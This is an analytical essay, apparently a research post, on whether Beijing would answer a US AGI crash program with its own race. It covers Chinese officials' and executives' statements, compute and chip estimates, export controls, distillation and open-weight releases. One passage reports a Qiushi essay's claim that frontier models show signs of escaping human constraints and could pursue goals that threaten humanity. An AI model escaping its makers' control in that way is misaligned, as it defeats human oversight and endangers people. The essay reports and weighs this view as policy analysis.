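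This episode is also a rough test of how Beijing reacts to an American breakthrough. The Politburo began mentioning AGI within months of ChatGPT's release, but what followed was a modest funding round and a licensing system, not a mobilization. The comparison is limited because ChatGPT came from a private company and was nowhere near AGI. Still, the episode is weak evidence against Gwern's scenario, in which Chinese leaders react to an American success almost at once.

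ChinaTalk's editors judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy, because they found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. They added that "China" was too broad a subject, since some founders wanted to build AGI, officials wanted practical gains, and investors wavered. They also warned that the debate reflected only the situation at the time, and said they would change their minds if the state or big investors began to centralize resources and changed their public tone.

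### Ó hÉigeartaigh's case against the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who studied the Chinese term for AGI, goes further than the Skeptic. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in the second half of 2025 that the race to AGI is real but is among American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. By their account, the companies invoke China when asking Washington for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and relief from state regulation. Commissions and think tanks have then used the same threat to argue for a Manhattan Project.

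Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. The advisers see current methods as a promising step that probably won't be enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also think it is unclear whether the top leaders want AGI as Americans define it. The leaders mainly want to move the economy away from cheap exports. A 2024 Party resolution promised more room for private business, which suggests that the government is not preparing to take over its AI labs. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI, also describes China's approach as pragmatic and centered on the economy in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

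Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the think tanks RAND and CSET among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's view that the US had to stop China from getting to AGI first. That explains why Washington came to believe in a race, but the belief could still be true even if companies that promoted it had an interest in it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is more measured, and calls the competition real but the usual American account of it incomplete.

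Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't dismiss the reasoning behind the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let whoever is ahead keep their advantage indefinitely. If Chinese leaders came to agree, they would have the same motive to hurry that Americans have. Their present doubts about AGI are about the technology, so new results could change their minds even if their goals stayed the same.

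A US crash program would also weaken his argument. As long as it is companies that are racing, Beijing can treat talk of Chinese AGI as lobbying, but it could not so easily dismiss a large program funded by Congress.

### Officials and scholars in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Chinese public figures were talking about AI more urgently. In July, Xi called for an overhaul of the country's innovation system to beat foreign technology rivals, according to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper also reported that Huang Ping, a public policy scholar in Shenzhen, described AI as an existential "knockout game" with the United States.

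Huang was a hawk who wanted China to win the AI race, but his proposals were nearly the opposite of a centralized Manhattan Project. Zhou (2026) reports in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* that he wanted strong backing for open-source AI to counter expensive closed American models. He also wanted to move basic research from state universities to leading technology companies because he thought rigid official metrics were stifling creativity. Huang is an assistant dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen) and published his article on a research institute's social media account, so he was lobbying the government, not speaking for it.

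Xi spoke at length about AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, praising openness and calling for AI to always remain under human control. Chinese officials take their cues from him, but he was addressing a largely foreign audience. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, staff writer Irene Zhang said such speeches set a general direction and contain few specific policies. Host Jordan Schneider compared this one to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, which presented China as open for business. Within weeks of that speech, China put economic pressure on South Korea. Schneider and his colleagues thought Chinese policy still treated AI as a normal technology, something like the internet, that a country should spread widely and secure well.

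#### The security minister's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in September in a magazine of the internet regulator. He runs China's main civilian intelligence service, which would probably help inform Xi about the nature and progress of an American program. Chen called AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among the major powers. In summarizing Xi's guidance, he wrote that China is to use its system for mobilizing nationwide resources, rely on itself, and emphasize an "application-oriented approach" (translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

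This is the whole-nation system, and Chen's summary applies it to AI in general, not just to chips and the other technologies listed in the Five-Year Plan. The leadership therefore has no objection in principle to mobilizing for AI. For now, it wants to mobilize for applications, but a later order could use the same system for a different goal.

Chen worried mostly about what people do with AI. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists political rumors, cyberattacks, foreign spies collecting data, and changes in warfare among his concerns. He also complained about foreign restrictions on technology. None of the dangers listed involves an AI escaping its makers' control. Similarly, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate nightmare was people using AI to tear society apart.

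That month Beijing also dismissed American calls to slow AI development, Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic, had proposed to "pace the frontier", and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed. China regarded the warnings behind such proposals as fearmongering.

Beijing's refusal to slow down is weak evidence that it is racing to AGI, because a government that saw AI as an ordinary source of growth would also refuse. The refusal does make a general slowdown look harder to negotiate, since Beijing turned one down even when American company heads were asking for it.

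#### The *Qiushi* essay

The year's most alarming language came from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. On November 16 it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), signed Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

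According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key term more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The Party press had also discussed such matters before, as in January, when the People's Daily printed a conversation with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

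The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing went on to recommend room for industry to experiment, firm red lines, help for poorer countries, and international cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay doesn't call for a slowdown or for a national program to get to AGI first. The proposal to start with subjects like disaster relief suggests that the Party doesn't think an intelligence explosion is close.

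The essay also differs from what other observers had found months before. That summer, the Asia Society reported that regulators were focused mainly on politically sensitive content and that the leading labs treated safety as a matter of compliance. In September, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. The *Qiushi* essay could mark the start of a change, or it could be one writer's sentence that the editors let through. If the leadership came to believe the essay's claim, the effect on policy would be unclear. A lead in AI would look far more valuable, which favors matching a US crash program, but so would an agreement to keep everyone's systems under control. Days after the essay appeared, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails for AI.

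### What company heads say they are building

Chinese executives talk about AGI much more freely than officials do. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has called it "our destination". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, described it as the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, spoke of research on superintelligence and of planning to lead the world. (ChinaTalk collected all three statements for its Believer.)

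In early 2025, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called AGI his company's ultimate goal. He defined it as AI that could do more than 80 percent of what humans can do, which is a lower standard than the usual American one. His argument was commercial. He reasoned that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. That argument would make just as much sense if another company built AGI before Alibaba did.

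Other business leaders disagree. Robin Li of Baidu has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, says in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Ren Zhengfei of Huawei contrasts the American pursuit of AGI with China's focus on practical problems. A crash program would need Huawei's chips. Qian wrote in spring 2026 that Beijing was "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

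#### Self-improving AI

Qian found that many Chinese scientists and founders expect AI to improve itself by a different route than American labs envision. The American version of recursive self-improvement takes place mainly in software. In the Chinese version described by Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, a model first learns to understand language, images and the physical world. Engineers then give it "hands and feet", it acts, and the results go back into its training. Wu has argued that existing data alone aren't enough for this loop to work, because they contain only what people have already expressed.

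Qian points out that this theory suits a country with many factories and too few chips, and she thinks the chip shortage and the belief in the theory developed together. She also expects the theory to shape any future Chinese race for AGI. If Beijing went all out for AGI, it might not build the kind of software system that American labs are after. Observers who watched only for giant training clusters could then miss part of a Chinese program, because it would also include fleets of robots and the facilities that train them.

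But some Chinese labs also work on the software route without describing it as recursive self-improvement. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. It described the work in terms of the AI+ adoption targets. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. Qian concludes that mentions of AGI are a bad measure of how hard China is pushing at the frontier. This also weakens the case of analysts who infer from a lack of such talk that nobody is trying.

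Companies became more open about the subject over the year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads model development at Xiaomi, told policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be AI's biggest trend over the next year. According to jacquesthibs, by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies had started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A company with those beliefs would work hard on AI that can do most jobs, but wouldn't expect the first company to build it to gain a permanent lead.

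#### Company ambition and state policy

The state isn't in charge of any of this, so it doesn't amount to mirroring. Executives also have reasons to exaggerate. Zhang gave his interview just before Zhipu sold shares to the public. At a January 2026 summit that Zhipu co-hosted, Tang was much more cautious, saying that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed, Geopolitechs reported.

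Companies are not fully separate from the state, though. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025. That April, Xi and the rest of the Politburo were briefed on AI by Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Qian noticed that the Five-Year Plan's sentence on AGI closely follows terms leading scientists were already using, such as swarm intelligence. She also found state-backed labs presenting AGI research as a contribution to AI+. The scientists who want a national AGI effort therefore already have some access to the leadership, and the launch of an American crash program would give them a much stronger argument for funding.

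### Predicting Beijing's reaction to a shock

Nearly all of these speakers were describing China as it was when they spoke. It would be much harder for them to say what their government would do after a US crash program began, because Xi and a few people around him would make that decision, and engineers and investors would hear of it afterward.

Speakers also have reasons not to say exactly what they think. A Chinese researcher who tells an American visitor that a Manhattan Project for AGI would backfire may well believe it, but would have reason to say it anyway, since China benefits if Washington drops the idea. Officials, by contrast, are expected to seem calm and confident in public, so they may understate their concern. Visitors who already dislike the idea of a race may also remember warnings better than indifferent replies.

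Even people who speak frankly are bad at predicting how a shock will change their minds. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known Chinese venture capitalist, called believers in AGI delusional in early 2024. A year later, he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. If asked in 2024 how he would react to a breakthrough, he would probably have given the wrong answer. He was responding to a Chinese company's success, though, rather than to an American government program.

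Schneider made the same point about the government in July 2026. He thought its relaxed view of AI might be right, but might also be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong". He didn't doubt that Beijing could change course if something frightened it, such as an openly released Chinese model that was very good at hacking. A scare like that could just as easily lead Beijing to restrict its labs as to fund them heavily.

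Washington has meanwhile partly tested the suggestion from Todd's contact, through its language about the Genesis Mission and its creation of the Super Intelligence Force. The *Qiushi* essay came out six weeks after the Force was created. Its complaints about unnamed countries were about export controls and exclusive clubs, and it didn't mention an American AGI program. Rhetoric about dominance doesn't seem to have been enough by itself, but Todd's contact was talking about a real state-led project.

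## Money and chips: could China run a rival program?

To match an American program, China would need money, electricity and a very large number of advanced chips. It has the electricity and could find the money, but US export controls keep it short of chips. The shortage also makes Chinese spending hard to interpret, because it limits how much companies can spend on chips.

### Spending, compute and electricity

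Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese spending is harder to add up. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an earlier LessWrong discussion, put American companies' investment at four to five times that of their Chinese counterparts. If that ratio still held, Chinese companies would spend about $130 billion to $160 billion in 2026, though this is a rough guess. Chinese companies also have less income to invest. The country's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

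The Chinese state could make up some of the difference. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a new national venture fund of about $138 billion for AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and similar fields, and provinces run many funds too. Even if the whole national fund went to AI in a single year, it would equal only about a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend. But a government that wanted a crash program wouldn't have to rely on venture funds. The Apollo program cost about 0.8 percent of US GDP at its peak, and the same share of China's GDP would be roughly $150 billion a year.

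Compute is the bigger problem. Analysts usually count it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates China's share at around 11 percent when measured by power use, which gives more weight to less efficient chips.

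Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the estimate. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

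Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The estimate is based on satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the site's cooling equipment.

China has the advantage in electricity. Governments measure power generation directly, and China generates more than twice as much as the United States. Horinger's figures work out to about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 in an Nvidia server needs about 1.3, so Huawei's chips use much more power for the same computing. China has enough electricity to make up for this, since two million H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency would need about 4.2 gigawatts, well under 1 percent of what the country generates.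 One prediction in the LessWrong discussion was that China could overtake the US in compute after 2030, when American data centers would be running short of power and China might have mastered the most advanced chipmaking machines.

### How export controls limit Chinese compute

Washington restricts China's access to both finished chips and the means of making them. It banned sales of the most advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Controls on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, prevent China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, from matching its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Epoch AI expects TSMC to fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area until at least 2030. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does roughly half as much arithmetic per second as an Nvidia H100.

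Memory is the tightest limit for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Huawei will make 1.5 million chips that year. Half will use slower memory, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100s in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's likely output.

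Chinese chips are also harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If it is, a state program could rely on Chinese chips much sooner than DeepSeek's experience suggested.

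Chinese companies have gotten around the controls mainly by smuggling chips and by renting them in foreign data centers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines court cases with journalists' reports on the black market. US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad until the Commerce Department introduced a new restriction in November 2026, which The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes as a threat to methods the companies had long relied on. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese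 AI model development* (2026).

### Why Beijing limited imports of the H200

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had approved for export there. McGuire calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing then limited imports to protect its domestic chip industry, according to Brookings, and shipments had stalled by spring 2026. Beijing had also restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington lifted its own restrictions in July 2025.

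The restriction makes sense as industrial policy. Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, so unlimited imports would take customers from Huawei just as it was trying to improve. Companies that have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its hardware and software, which Huawei can then fix. IFP, a think tank in Washington, predicted that Beijing would create artificial demand for Chinese chips in this way even if the US sold better ones.

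But the policy would set back anyone in a hurry. The H200 does about as much arithmetic as the H100 and has more memory, so three million of them would provide more compute than Huawei is likely to produce in 2026, 2027 and 2028 combined. If Beijing had put reaching AGI quickly above everything else, it would have bought as many as Washington allowed and protected Huawei later. Because Beijing gave up valuable compute, its decision is better evidence of its priorities than a planning document.

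But a government preparing for a long race might also have limited the H200. Relying on Nvidia's chips leaves China dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off, and Washington would be most likely to do so during a crash program. The new rule on foreign data centers suggests that fear of a cutoff was reasonable. When Beijing limited the H200, Chinese companies could also still rent advanced chips abroad, so the decision hurt them less than it seems. Still, it shows that China's leaders didn't expect the next two or three years to decide who wins.

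### How much compute China could pool

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that a US program could gather about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The estimate extrapolates from Nvidia's revenue and assumes that the government would consolidate private companies' chips and that investment would reach a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's. A 100-day training run on all those chips would use roughly 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 500 times as many as were used to train the largest model known in July 2025.

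If the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China made up a third of the country's compute, its total at the end of 2025 was about 2 million. A rough check using Google's compute gives the same total. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world's compute, so the world had about 20 million, and China's share was 10 percent. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a forecast that China's own count would reach 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025, equal to about a million H100s. That lower figure would fit if the count missed most of the smuggled chips.

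The table adds Huawei's output and smuggled chips for each later year, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| End of year | Huawei's output that year | Smuggled that year | Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 2027 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 2028 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 2029 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 10.8 |
| 2030 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 26.3 |

The Huawei figures for 2026 and 2028 come from Epoch AI. The 2027 figure assumes that Huawei can keep up its output after the foreign memory runs out. The 2030 figure is the middle of Epoch AI's range of 12 to 18 million for a very optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production, and the 2029 figure is an interpolation. The calculation also assumes that smuggling continues at its estimated 2025 rate, Nvidia sells nothing legally to China, no chips wear out, and Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals contribute nothing. It excludes chips rented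 abroad, because Washington could cut off access to them. It also assumes that every Chinese company hands over all its chips, which would shut down most of the country's AI services.

On these assumptions, China would have 4.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, less than a fifth of the 27 million in the US. It would reach 27 million in early 2031, a little over three years after the US. Without the assumed expansion of memory production, which is optimistic, it would take much longer.

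However, the US would keep adding chips during those three years, and the figure of 27 million is already too low. If about 72 percent of the world's compute is American, the US had some 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output adds about 17 million. That brings the US total to 31 million by the end of 2026, a year before Berg and Ho's date, even without counting the chips that Google and Amazon design. This is about nine times China's total for the end of 2026.

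China would close a ninefold gap in ln(9) ÷ ln(Chinese growth ÷ US growth) years, where growth is the factor by which compute multiplies each year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year. If American compute grew at that rate, China would catch up in about 4.7 years with fourfold annual growth, or in 12 years with threefold growth. In the table, Chinese compute grows only 1.7-fold in 2026 and about 2.4-fold in 2030, its best year, so the gap would widen throughout the decade.

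China could still train a very large model. By Berg and Ho's method, its 3.4 million H100-equivalents in late 2026 could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, some 60 times as many as were used to train the largest model known in July 2025. The actual total would be lower, because the chips are spread across many sites, come from different makers and, in Huawei's case, run less efficiently than their specifications suggest. China therefore has enough compute to attempt AGI if AGI requires no more than this, but it can't beat the US on scale alone before 2030.

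### Following instead of racing

Steve Hsu's contacts in China expected to catch up a few years after any American breakthrough and then win on cost. This is the fast-follower argument. The leader pays for failed experiments, and its successes show everyone else which methods are worth trying. A follower can learn from published papers and released models, then focus on doing the same thing more cheaply. DeepSeek's V3.2, for example, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute.

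In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the US would do with a lead of about a year. It could try to sabotage Chinese AI by hacking, seek a ban, backed by air strikes, on rival systems, license its AGI to Beijing, or just enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubts that advocates of a race have settled on any of these. If he is right, coming second might do China little harm, but Chinese leaders would have much less reason to wait if they expected sabotage or force.

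#### The gap in months

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, the US government's testing center, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of web design, and *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) declared the race reset. The blogger scaling01 checked that claim in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), using an index that combines many tests on one scale, and found that Kimi K3 was level with American models released 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier.

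The gap also depends on the task. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

By the autumn, observers disagreed about which way the gap was moving. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that it had fallen to a record low of about 3 percent. Later that month the testing company Artificial Analysis made its index harder by adding real software engineering and scientific research tasks. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are US Models Ahead Again?"), by the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), notes that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now scores 47 on the new index and ranks 12th, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That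 model had ranked fourth on the old version, so part of its drop comes from the new test. The best estimates put the gap at about four to eight months, but they all date from before August, and it has probably grown since.

#### Distillation

Part of China's speed comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The most useful outputs are now records of how the stronger model works through a long task, including its mistakes and corrections. In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic reported a larger operation in September.

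These are one company's findings about its competitors, and the Chinese companies haven't confirmed all the details, but independent evidence supports the general picture. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output.

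Nobody knows how much of Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation. scaling01 found that by one index they had improved faster than American labs since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain that, but so could the ease of catching up or a focus on the skills that popular tests measure. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation, since Chinese labs also publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognize.

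#### When the leader keeps its best models private

A fast follower needs access to what the leader has made, and American companies are already reducing that access. Their new barriers to distillation, together with the rule on foreign data centers, have delayed Zhipu's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A follower would have even less to copy from a secret government program.

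Including unreleased models, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, changes the comparison. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't sell it to the public, and its staff had been using a version since February. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach its level between December 2026 and March 2027, about 9 to 11 months after the announcement. That is roughly twice the gap found by looking back from Kimi K3.

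AI that speeds up research would be a more serious problem for a follower. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because AI now does much of the research. If a Chinese company kept improving at the old rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as that company would in almost 23 months, and the company would fall another 11 months behind. This is a pessimistic case, because Chinese companies also use AI in their research. Qi, who describes this mechanism, says there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in speed.

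The cost advantage that Hsu's contacts counted on has also shrunk, because some OpenAI and Google models now score higher and still cost little per task. Following the US could still work if the methods leaked or China stole the model itself. But it worked well between 2023 and mid-2026 partly because American companies sold their best models soon after building them. A US crash program would probably end that, giving Beijing more reason to start its own program or step up espionage. Espionage would be cheaper because China has so few chips.

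### Spending as evidence of intentions

Chinese companies want more compute than they have. They bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the US restricted them in 2025, and they have also used smuggled chips and rented others abroad. They spend less than American companies partly because of US export controls and partly because their revenue is low, so their spending is weak evidence of how much they want to build AGI.

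The government's decisions are better evidence of its aims, because it had alternatives. It chose to protect Huawei when it could have imported more H200s, and it has left the country's chips spread across many companies. Both decisions make sense if the leadership wants a strong AI industry over the long run and isn't in a hurry to reach AGI. But it could also be planning to secure the chip supply first and race later, and we can't yet tell which from spending figures.

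Beijing could reverse either decision without much difficulty. It could order companies to hand over their chips within weeks, but it could no longer count on buying H200s, since Washington would probably stop the sales once the US program began.

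## Open-weight releases and adoption: is diffusion a choice?

The most visible evidence that China prefers diffusion is that its companies release powerful models for free and its government pushes adoption. But they may be doing both because China lacks the chips to race to AGI. In that case, China's leaders might change course once they had more chips or felt more threatened. If they chose diffusion for economic reasons instead, a US crash program would give them little reason to drop it.

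### What Chinese companies release and who uses it

The best-known Chinese open-weight families are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, and the small ones run on a laptop. DeepSeek is known for a few very large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, described it as the world's largest open model. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), so most users pay a company to host them.

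Researchers measure the use of these models in several ways. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines scientific papers. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* ("Chinese Models Lead in Usage for a 32nd Week"), reports figures from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models and counts usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

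| Measure | Chinese share | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | 56% of the total by March 2026 | Every request for a model's files, including automated ones | Use after the download, and other sites such as China's ModelScope |
| New derived models on Hugging Face | 70% in February 2026 | Published adaptations of an existing model | Adaptations that companies keep private |
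| Tokens on OpenRouter | 57.6% in the week to December 6, 2026, against 9% for US models | Text processed by the ten most-used models, as a share of all traffic | Companies' own services, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps |
| Requests on OpenRouter | 43.9% that week, against 46.9% for US companies | Calls to models from the four leading companies of each country | The same as for tokens |
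| Research papers | 60.5% of open-weight use | Papers that use only one family of models | Use outside research |

Download counts are skewed toward small models. About three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which automated software tests may download repeatedly. This skew is the main reason Qwen accounts for 942 million of China's 1.15 billion downloads. DeepSeek has far fewer downloads overall but 47 percent of those for the very largest models. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one to the count. Lambert and Brand still trust the overall trend because other measures of usage move the same way.

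Lambert and Brand put Chinese models' share of downloads at about 62 percent in the year to March 2026. Hugging Face (2026) gives a lower figure, 41 percent over a year, probably because it includes many kinds of models that Lambert and Brand left out.

Chinese models have a huge lead in OpenRouter's token figures, but more than a third of all the tokens went through a single cheap DeepSeek model. Requests are split almost evenly between Chinese and US models. The two measures differ because one request to an AI agent working through a long task can use as many tokens as thousands of short questions. The token lead is also volatile. Among the top ten models, China's token total fell from about nine times the US total to 6.4 times in one week.

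In late November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on writing code, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent, according to Liu (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* ("Chinese Models First in Usage for a 30th Week"). A year earlier, only one Chinese model had been among the nine most used on the site. Chinese companies have quickly won a great deal of routine work, while American companies still earn more from the most valuable tasks.

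American companies also build products on Chinese models. In August 2026 the legal technology company Harvey released a model based on Kimi K3, according to *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), a Korean-language report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Chinese models hardly ever appear in US patents, but Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) attribute this to legal caution and strategic disclosure more than to lack of use in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*.

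### Why companies give their models away

Each company has its own commercial reasons for releasing open weights. Graylin argues that Alibaba opened Qwen to sell cloud services, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to win over developers. Open release also saves chips. A startup with limited compute struggles to serve many users while training its next model, but if it publishes the weights, other companies can serve those users on their own hardware. The startup also gets customers abroad without a sales force there.

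This explanation fits the differences between companies. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Its Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, so the company has less need for outsiders to spread its technology. Alibaba long kept its best models closed too, and Graylin reported in 2026 that the company was still debating whether openness was worth the lost revenue. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open release of a top-tier Max model. Government policy was the same for both companies, so it can't explain why they chose differently.

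The state has still helped. The five-year plan adopted in 2021 encouraged open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and data, and AI+ calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, conclude that government support played a substantial role but wasn't the only cause, and that it may not continue. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes the division of labor with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The authorities could also stop a release, so each one has at least their tacit consent.

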